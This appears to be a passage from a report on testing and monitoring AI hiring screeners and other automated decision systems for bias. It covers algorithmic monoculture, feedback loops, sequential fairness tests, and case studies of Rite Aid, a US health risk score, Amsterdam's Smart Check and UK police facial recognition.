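Most of that increase seems legitimate, because the finished models gave more weight to skills and experience and so agreed more often about which candidate was stronger. But they also shared a bias against older people. For candidates with the same skills and work history, the exclusion rate was 20.1% when the graduation date implied an age of 45 to 58 and 14.5% when it implied 22 to 35. Across combinations of race, gender and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

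The profiles were short and the models were small enough to run on a single processor, so these rates may not apply to commercial screeners. But they show that an employer can't assume another vendor's screener will make different mistakes.

Medical systems can have the same problem. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real cases, all seven AI systems missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer. A hospital that used a second system to check the first would often have got the same wrong answer from both. The benchmark concentrates on cases that are hard for AI systems, so these figures do not show how often systems share errors in routine care.

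*Humanless Resources*, Privacy International's investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. This randomness might let a candidate who failed at one employer pass at another using the same tool, but it could equally cause a good candidate to fail.

### Whether a shared algorithm is unfair

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a monoculture can hurt employers. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own rankings. Two separate rankings contain more information than one, and a firm with its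 own ranking may spot a good candidate the other missed.

In 2022, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that systemic exclusion on a large scale is unfair to the applicants excluded, even if the algorithm is accurate overall. Creel has since argued that these applicants could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to others. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

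Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply to the critics in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all, even if every firm uses the same ranking. Suppose two firms have one vacancy each, and their shared algorithm ranks Ana first, Ben second and Carl third. The first firm hires Ana and rejects Ben. The second firm then hires Ben, because Ana is no longer available. Carl gets no job. If the firms used different algorithms, someone else might miss out instead, but two vacancies would still leave one of the three candidates without a job.

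On this view, the calculation with ten employers is misleading because it counts every pass as an opportunity, however many people reach the cut-off, while employers have a limited number of vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan add that passing a screen does little for someone who still doesn't get a job.

They are right that systemic rejection by screeners is not a measure of unemployment. But the argument works less well for a fixed cut-off like the one in the pymetrics data. Ben moves up when Ana leaves the pool because the second firm ranks whoever remains. If the system had instead scored Ben 0.45 and labelled him "do not recommend", he would have kept that label after Ana took the other job. A recruiter who ran short of candidates might go back to people with that label, but nobody knows how often that happened.

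The total number of jobless people also doesn't measure whether the right people got the jobs. Suppose a parser cannot read a nurse's foreign certificate. If only one hospital uses the parser, the nurse can find work at another. If every hospital uses it, the vacancies may still be filled, but the same fault keeps the nurse out of all of them. Hedden and Raghavan accept a version of this point when they discuss accuracy. In their simulations, firms with independent algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate algorithm. A shared algorithm that averaged all the independent estimates did best, although they acknowledge that building one may be impractical.

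They also question whether a monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole racial or other social group. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 different algorithms are to all share that bias. But with 90 algorithms, people can end up jobless even if none ranks them near the bottom, for example if each firm has one vacancy and prefers somebody else. Which arrangement is worse for a group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. The age results also suggest that ten models from different companies can share a bias, and so offer less protection than one would expect from their number.

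Some philosophers think fairness requires giving everyone with a reasonable claim to a job some chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that candidates are not equally qualified, so it isn't obvious that an employer owes the weaker ones a random chance of being hired. A shared algorithm could also include some randomness if fairness required it.

They also doubt that a monoculture would leave the same people out of work year after year, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. The pymetrics system was less responsive, because its models judged applicants on game results that new qualifications could not change for up to 330 days.

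Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a monoculture can help, because discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. The pymetrics study gives this some support, since the researchers could follow people between employers only because one vendor held all the records. But those records had existed for years while the pooled results looked acceptable, so a single algorithm helps only if someone independent can examine it properly.

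Successful applicants may also benefit. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm could hire one person and candidates chose between offers. When all the firms used the same model, the people who found jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because the top candidates received several offers. With a shared model, applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job, compared with about a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. A shared model therefore reduced the advantage of people with the time to send many applications.

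The argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to every use of AI. If every hospital's system misses the same fracture, no other patient benefits from the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

### What one deployer can find out

A single employer can detect the first effect of a monoculture from its own records by calculating impact ratios for each job and for all jobs together. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators do the same, and note that official guidance for New York City's mandatory audits appears to merge data from several employers. An employer that receives only a vendor's pooled ratio should ask for the counts for its own vacancies.

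The hospital can also check whether its own screening repeatedly rejects the same people. Suppose 200 people each applied for three jobs there, and each job's screener rejected 40% of them. If the decisions were independent, about 13 people would be rejected from all three jobs. If the actual number is 50, a manager should read those people's applications. Some may be weak, but others may share a feature that the system handles badly.

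The vendor should be able to answer some simple questions:

- Do other employers use the same model?
- Does the system reuse an applicant's earlier answers or test results, and for how long?
- Can an applicant correct the data or take the test again?

An employer considering a second vendor can test both products on the same applications, using ones that a manager has already judged good enough, and count how many both reject. If the two products mostly reject the same ones, buying the second would give applicants little extra protection.

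An employer cannot tell from its own records whether the people it rejects are also rejected elsewhere. Finding out requires data on the same applicants from several employers, which a large vendor may have but its customers do not. Bone and colleagues conclude that individual firms will struggle even to identify the problem, and want regulators to use standardised audits to compare firms. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to seek vendors' data and legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access to it. They warn that their findings may make vendors less willing to share data voluntarily.

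Employers can look for shared faults in their screeners without exchanging real applicants' details. Suppose five hospitals each run the same 200 test applications through their own screeners, and managers have judged all 200 suitable for interview. If each screener wrongly rejects 20% and the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a particular application is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The hospitals should therefore expect no application to be rejected by all five. If 15 are, the managers can look for what those 15 have in common. This would not show how many real people are affected, but it could help the hospitals find a shared fault before it affects many more.

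An employer can also give wrongly rejected applicants another chance by having a recruiter read a random tenth of the rejected applications, without seeing the scores, and letting the recruiter overrule the rejections. For an average position in the pymetrics data, the recruiter would read about 100 applications. If ten employers did this, someone rejected by all ten screeners would have a 65% chance of having at least one recruiter read their application.

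## How errors build up over repeated decisions, and how to monitor them

A shared model can spread one fault across many employers, but errors can also build up inside a single organisation. The hospital tests its screener on a few thousand applications at most and may then use it for years. Over that time, a rare fault can affect many people, and it can also get worse.

### What a clean test leaves open

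A clean result on 300 test applications leaves room for a failure rate of up to 1%, as it did for the hospital's summaries. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The shortcut is called the rule of three:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

A 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures in a million decisions. Lowering the upper limit on the estimated rate to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real cases.

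Small gaps between groups also affect more people as volume grows. If a screener passes 50% of men and 48% of women, the impact ratio is 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold. But if 100,000 women apply, 2,000 more of them fail than would at the men's rate.

### Decisions that shape the next data

The arithmetic above assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate can rise if a system learns from records that its own decisions helped to create. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this problem in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers discover crimes only where they patrol, so each day's patrols influence the next day's predictions.

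The researchers modelled the process as an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn.

In the example below, police find a crime on 10% of patrols in area A and 20% of patrols in area B. Each area starts with 10 recorded crimes, and the police make 100 patrols before they update the records. The figures are averages, not random draws.

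| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of all records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 57% |
| 2 | 43 | 57 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 62% |
| 3 | 38 | 62 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 65% |
| 4 | 35 | 65 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 68% |

Area B has two-thirds of the crime, so it would get 67% of patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime. B's share passes that level in the fourth round and keeps rising. After about 50 rounds, B gets 90% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets every patrol, even if the two areas' crime rates are as close as 10% and 11%.

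If crime rates in A and B are equal, the urn model does not correct an initial imbalance in the records. With 60 records from A and 40 from B, 60% of patrols go to A and account for about 60% of the crimes found, which seems to confirm the original records.

The researchers also simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

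Their remedy is to discard some records of the crimes patrols discover, keeping each record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. For example, if 40 patrols in area A find 4 crimes and 60 in area B find 12, the police keep, on average, 60% of A's records and 40% of B's. That leaves 2.4 and 4.8 records, which matches the true ratio of one to two.

This result comes from a proof and simulations, not from measurements in a police force. It also assumes that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate in both areas. If officers record minor offences more readily in one area, the remedy may not work.

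Hiring has a similar loop if a vendor retrains a screener on the employer's staff, because the employer learns how people perform only after hiring them. If the screener rejects almost everyone trained abroad, the next version will have little evidence of how well such people perform. This problem does not arise if the screener is never retrained on the employer's hires.

### Several stages in a row

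Small disadvantages also multiply when an applicant has to pass several stages. Take a process with a screener, a video interview and a final interview, each of which passes 50% of group A and 45% of group B. The impact ratio at each stage is 0.9. If 1,000 people from each group apply, about 125 from group A and 91 from group B get through all three:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the whole process does not. This is only a calculation, and in a real process a later stage may favour the group that lost out earlier. The hospital therefore has to count people at every stage and at the end.

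### Reviewers who follow the AI

At one of those stages, a person usually checks the screener's recommendations. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this review protects applicants. The researchers analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each of 16 jobs, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded decisions that selected him, so each remaining decision favoured one group by two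 candidates to one.

Participants first chose without AI and then with simulated recommendations. The moderate bias either matched the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates or reversed them. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that favoured White candidates.

| AI recommendations | Higher-paid jobs | Lower-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
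| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates about as often as it did. The AI sometimes strongly influenced even people who doubted it. Among those who called its recommendations poor, the share of decisions favouring White candidates for higher-paid jobs still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

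Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, like the tests used in workplace bias training. Their choices shifted by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this result is weak support for relying on training.

The experiment made it easy to agree with the AI. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following a biased recommendation did not mean hiring someone worse, and nobody saw enough decisions to notice a pattern. A ward manager with more time and knowledge of the job might disagree more often, but the hospital should not count on it. Reviewers can also add their own bias. A preliminary study, *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025), found that high AI scores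 helped male candidates more than female ones.

In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson's team argues that rules requiring human involvement fall short because reviewers do not adequately spot and correct the AI's bias. This is a good argument against a rule that only requires someone to approve the result, but a weaker one against having reviewers decide before they see the score, since participants chose fairly evenly without recommendations. The hospital could have recruiters decide first on a sample of applications, then check how often they change their minds after seeing the score.

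### Changes after launch

The screener and its applicants will also change. A recruitment campaign abroad might double the number of foreign certificates, a manager might add a sentence to the prompt, or the vendor might replace the model. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants struggled to keep up with vendors' releases and to detect drift, a gradual change in the data or in performance.

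The best field evidence that passing a test before launch is not enough comes from the pymetrics models. The vendor checked them before delivery, but some later showed adverse impact, and nobody knows why.

### Monitoring the hospital's screener

The hospital can begin with a shadow trial, in which the screener scores real applications but recruiters decide without seeing the scores. After two months, the hospital would have about 500 applications to compare. A ward manager should read the applications where the screener's score and the recruiters' decision conflict, because either could be wrong.

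Next, the hospital can introduce the screener for one group of wards, with automatic rejection switched off. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 6*, which sets requirements for government agencies, calls for monitoring bias measures during a phased launch and throughout later use. It also calls for evaluating off-the-shelf products for bias, especially when the supplier provides little evidence.

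For every application, the hospital should log the date, the configuration version, the text that the parser extracted, the score and the recruiter's decision. If selection rates change in April, analysts can then use the version number to check whether the vendor changed something in March. Rao and colleagues note that logs are often scattered across different systems, so analysts should check early that they can match the vendor's records with the hospital's.

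After every change, the analyst reruns the same edge-case tests used before launch. Running them every three months is also worthwhile, in case the vendor has changed something without announcing it. The hospital should keep some cases secret from the vendor and replace a few each year, so that nobody can adjust the product to pass them.

Complaints and appeals can reveal faults the hospital did not think to test for, but only if somebody looks at them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company, which has to respond. The process handles complaints one at a time, but academics have found worrying trends by analysing them together. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a framework for using such reports to identify systemic harm.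 The hospital could start by comparing who complains with who applies. If 5% of applicants trained abroad but they make 6 of 20 complaints, the analyst should investigate. A lack of complaints proves little, partly because some people find reporting too much trouble.

A random sample of rejected applications can include people who do not complain. If a manager reads 25 sampled applications a month without seeing the scores, that is 300 a year. By the rule of three, finding no wrong rejections among those 300 would suggest that less than about 1% of rejections are wrong. The sample also weakens the feedback loop, because the hospital can interview some of the people the screener rejected.

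Rao and colleagues found no agreed baselines or thresholds for monitoring, and workshop participants were unsure what to do after an anomaly. NIST (2026) also lists how often to check as an open question. The limits below are therefore judgements, and the hospital should write them down before launch.

| What to check | When | Start a new audit if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edge cases | After every change and every three months | A result breaches the limits set before launch |
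| Selection rates by group, job and stage | Monthly | The sequential test described below raises an alarm |
| Rejected applications | 25 a month | Two or more were wrong |
| Complaints and appeals | Monthly | A group's share is at least twice its share of applicants |
| Recruiters' decisions | Every three months | Their choices change markedly when they see the scores |
| Mix of applicants | Monthly | A group's share doubles or halves |

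### Checking often without too many false alarms

Testing a fair screener every month raises the risk of at least one false alarm, just as testing many groups at once does. If each monthly test has a 5% risk and uses new applicants, the risk over a year is 46%. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) found in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* that repeated tests of this kind sometimes raised false alarms in more than half of runs.

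One correction is to halve the permitted risk of a false alarm at each check, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the twelfth check the permitted risk is about 0.001%, and the analyst would need very strong evidence to report a gap that opened in the last month.

Chugg and colleagues recommend a sequential test, which allows the analyst to look at the data at any time. It works like a series of bets that the system is unfair. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and takes one applicant from each group at a time. If *b* is the size of the bet, then:

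new stake = old stake × (1 + *b* × difference)

The difference is 1 if only the applicant from group A passes, −1 if only the applicant from group B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. With a bet of 0.2 on group A, the stake rises from 1 to 1.2 when only A passes. It rises to 1.44 if the same happens with the second pair, then falls to 1.15 if only B passes in the third.

If the screener is fair, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks it. The analyst therefore raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. The method adjusts the size and direction of each bet using only earlier results.

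The sequential test solves the problem of repeated checking, but it can still take years to detect a small gap when there are few applicants. If the true pass rates are 50% and 30%, a constant bet of 0.2 typically takes about 100 pairs to reach the alarm threshold of 20. The hospital has about 150 applicants from abroad each year, so that would take roughly eight months. If the rates are 50% and 45%, even the best constant bet takes about 1,200 pairs, or eight years.

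The analyst can also set a tolerance so that a small gap, such as one percentage point, does not eventually raise an alarm. This requires two bets, one for each direction of the gap, and an alarm threshold of 40 instead of 20.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and insurance data. In one trial, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The test kept false alarms within the limit and detected the change sooner than the halving method. The researchers trained the models themselves, so the results do not come from a live system. The test may also miss a short-lived gap.

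### Auditing individual decisions

An auditor can see from a selection rate that something is wrong, but not whom the system harmed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies counterfactual pairs to every decision after the system has made it. The auditor changes the applicant's protected characteristics, and details closely linked to them, to those of the advantaged group. The auditor then has the system rescore the application and flags the decision if the outcome changes.

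Barach tested this on US census records, treating a high income as advancing in a hiring process. The model standing in for a screener changed its decision in 8% of cases. In 0.9% of cases, a rejected person would have advanced. When Barach ranked decisions by how far the score moved, the top 5% contained 55% of these harmed people, compared with 6% in a review based on group membership. On these figures, about one in ten decisions in that top 5% would be harmful.

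That comparison is partly circular because Barach counts people as harmed if the second score reverses their rejection. An auditor who knows the cut-off can therefore list all of them without any ranking. The result shows how to find decisions that depend on the chosen characteristics, but nobody checked independently whether those people deserved to advance.

Correcting every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Education and working hours differed between the groups, and the method left them unchanged. The itemised explanations were also incomplete, because they come from a simpler approximation of the model. One woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, but the three factors named in her explanation accounted for only about 21 points of the 38-point rise.

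Barach also reports, without giving figures, that a threshold tuned on one distribution "transferred poorly" to another. If a hospital reviews every score change above ten points for healthcare assistants, the same limit may not work for porters. Barach advises setting the threshold again for each deployment, using a sample of cases that people have already judged.

Barach's model was a simple formula that always gave the same score for the same input. A language model's scores can vary, so the hospital would have to score each version several times, as in its paired tests. It could do this before rejections go out and send any flagged rejections to a recruiter.

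### When the screener fails a check

Suppose the June edge-case run shows that the screener now rejects qualified people with foreign certificates. The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to confirm the cause before correcting it, but applicants should not have to wait for that. The director of nursing can switch off automatic rejection the same day, and recruiters can read the applications themselves.

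Vadlamani and colleagues point out that repairs to a system in use have to be quick, which rules out retraining the whole model. The hospital can change the cut-off or the input instead. In the invented results below, the analyst tries both on 100 qualified local applications and 100 equivalent ones from abroad.

| Option | Local applications that pass | Foreign applications that pass | Foreign rate ÷ local rate |
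|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Lower the cut-off from 70 to 60 | 90 | 75 | 0.83 |
| Enter certificates by hand | 80 | 78 | 0.98 |

Lowering the cut-off helps both groups, but it does not fix the cause and gives recruiters more applications to read. Entering the certificates by hand is the less discriminatory alternative, and it meets the hospital's limit of 0.90. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-offs for different races or sexes. If no change works, the hospital should compare other products or stop using the screener for this job.

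The analyst then has to rerun all the edge cases, because a fix for one group can harm another. The new run should include certificates that the analyst did not use to develop the fix.

The hospital also owes a fresh review to the applicants it may have wrongly rejected. If the last clean run was on 1 March and the failure appeared on 1 June, about 38 people who trained abroad applied in between, and the hospital would need dated logs to identify them. A ward manager could read the rejected applications from this group in an afternoon. If the original vacancies are filled, the hospital can invite the qualified applicants to interview for the next ones.

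### Cost and privacy

Participants in the NIST workshops said organisations avoid monitoring partly because of its cost, especially the cost of human review. Some also struggled to find qualified staff. For the hospital, reading 25 rejected applications a month would take about two hours at five minutes each, and the analyst can automate most of the edge-case run. The shadow trial costs more because recruiters still do all their usual work. These costs reduce the savings from the screener, so the hospital should include them when deciding whether to buy one.

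Privacy is a harder problem, because the hospital cannot compare groups without holding sensitive data about applicants. Removing names from the logs is not enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and activity details can still identify a person. The hospital can keep ethnicity and disability in a separate file that only the analyst can open, and give managers totals instead of individual records. Even a total can identify someone if only one deaf person applied that month, so the analyst may need to combine several months before reporting.

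Deleting the logs quickly would protect applicants' privacy but make it impossible to reconsider their cases. A reasonable compromise is to keep the records until the hospital has completed the next clean run and the appeal period has ended, then delete the individual entries and keep the totals.

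## What happened when deployers tested and when they did not

The case for testing by deployers rests mostly on experiments and calculations, but four systems outside hiring provide evidence from real use. A US pharmacy chain did almost no testing before it used facial recognition on its customers. Outside researchers, not hospitals, exposed the bias in a widely used health score. Amsterdam abandoned a welfare system after testing it. British police kept using their face-matching software after learning that it was biased.

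### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid used facial recognition in some of its pharmacies to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Cameras compared each customer's face with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. If the similarity score passed a threshold, employees got an alert on their phones, usually without the score. Most watchlist entries carried an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

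The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged in a complaint that Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy. The vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot without measuring the rate of false alerts, expanded to more stores, and later changed vendors without asking for test results. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid settled the case, so no court ruled on these allegations.

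Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid employees recorded thousands of false alerts, although they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts. In the same months, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had put the person on the watchlist. Employees in the Bronx uploaded one photograph in May 2020 that led to over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts and marked all of those as bad matches, but Rite Aid left the photograph on the watchlist.

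Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false alert. They also called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to a photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid had never measured false alert rates by race, so the FTC relied on indirect evidence. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong.

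The choice of stores added to the disparity. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system:

(60% ÷ 20%) ÷ (40% ÷ 80%) = 6

Even software with equal error rates for everyone would have exposed customers in those areas to more false accusations.

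The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*. The FTC filed the case in December 2023, more than three years after the alerts it described.

### A health score that predicted spending

Hospitals often use a risk score to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial score of a kind that affected millions of Americans. The score used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was.

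Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other cannot easily get to a clinic, and her care costs $5,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly will rank the first patient higher, though both need the same help. Black patients in the United States were more often like the second patient because they had less access to care.

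Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so an auditor who compared the score with the costs it was designed to predict would have found little wrong. The researchers instead compared the score with medical records, including test results that show whether an illness is under control. At the score that qualified patients for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

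A simulation removed this disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, which raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also worked with the developer on a new target that combined health with cost, and this reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score as White patients by 84%. That result shows an improvement in the scores, but not how many patients got better care.

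A hospital could have done the same audit with the records it already had. It would have needed to question what was being predicted as well as how accurate the predictions were.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch officials had strong reasons to be careful with welfare algorithms. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts how an earlier one played a leading role in a childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned. In 2021, Amsterdam began its own experiment to build a fair system.

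Amsterdam developed and deployed Smart Check, which flagged applications for social assistance that might need further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the system learned from past applications, used 15 data points, and passed its results to an employee for checking.

Amsterdam tested its welfare model before launch and found that it was biased. The first version wrongly targeted migrants and men too often, according to The Digital Speaker's commentary *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The city then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

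In one common form of reweighting, the developer weights past cases so that each group has the same investigation rate. Suppose caseworkers had investigated 30% of 500 migrants and 15% of 500 non-migrants, or 22.5% overall. Each investigated migrant then counts as 0.75 of a case and each investigated non-migrant as 1.5 cases. Migrants who were not investigated count for slightly more than one case, and non-migrants who were not investigated for slightly less, so both groups have a weighted rate of 22.5%. A model trained on these data is less likely to associate migrants with investigation.

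The corrected model then processed real applications in a pilot. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women. The Digital Speaker reports that the bias had changed direction and now affected women and Dutch nationals. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough and scrapped it.

Nobody has established why the correction failed. Reweighting adjusts for patterns in past cases, which may not hold for new applicants. It can also balance each characteristic separately while leaving a bias against people who share a combination of them, such as Dutch women.

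The pilot worked as a test, although people the system wrongly flagged may still have been investigated. The city had promised in the register to decide afterwards whether the new method was better for residents, so stopping was a possible outcome from the start. The public knows the details mainly because Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw made a records request. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city released several versions of the model and data on how they had evaluated real applicants. The journalists published their findings in 2025.

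### Police facial recognition in Britain

#### The duty to check

South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned people in public places, and NEC's NeoFace software compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force in court.

Ed Bridges won his Court of Appeal case against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition software, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), partly because of the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their policies might discriminate. The judges found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent test, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, though they did not find that it was biased.

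The force had two main defences. The first was that an executive at its vendor, NEC, had described the training data as balanced by sex and ethnically varied, although NEC cited commercial reasons for not disclosing the data. The court said the force could not rely on a vendor's assurance because its duty was "non-delegable". The second defence was that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The judges rejected this too, because people also misidentify faces and because an officer's review would not show whether the software was biased.

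A police officer checked for bias in 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts, and the officer concluded that there was no ethnic bias. The court saw that this did not follow, because the force had deleted the data on everyone who passed without an alert. Without knowing the makeup of the crowd, the same alerts could reflect bias in either direction. If the crowd was 99.5% White, everyone else was about three times as likely as White people to cause a false alert, but if it was 95% White, everyone else was less than a third as likely.

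#### The national database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime. An officer submits a picture, for example from a security camera, and the software searches about 19 million custody photographs for similar faces. Forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

It commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software, which is made by Cognitec. In the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers compared photographs of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 custody images. To measure false matches, they searched for volunteers who were not in the database, so that every match was wrong. They also varied the threshold, the similarity score that a face must reach to count as a match.

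The first column of results gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database. The other columns give the share of searches that returned a wrong match when the person was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
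| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

In this test, a police force that chose a match threshold of 0.80 would have seen false matches in almost 10% of searches for Black women, compared with 0.1% for White women. At a threshold of 0.90, it would have seen no false matches.

The person at risk is the one in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect, rather than the one in the submitted picture. The two usually belong to the same ethnic group and sex. The laboratory estimated who would be the top wrong match at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women would make up 9% of these matches, although they account for about 1% of the arrests.

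A high threshold has drawbacks too. At 0.90, the software found 98% of Asian volunteers who were in the database but only 87% of Black volunteers. That would matter if police were trying to identify a missing or dead person.

#### The threshold that police reversed

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

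At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. How much this matters depends on how many of those leads were right. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, so if the police made a similar change, many of the lost leads may have been wrong. Alternatively, correct matches may score lower when the picture is poor, as it often is in real investigations, in which case more of the lost leads may have been right. Forces could have checked by following up a sample of them before asking for the old setting back.

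The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. The Home Office said only that the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold was about 0.80 or lower, in the range where false matches differed most between groups.

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year when the Home Office published the test in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of it only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

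The police reissued their training, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Home Office says the new algorithm can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Updating the old Cognitec software might have reduced bias sooner. Police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec says its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

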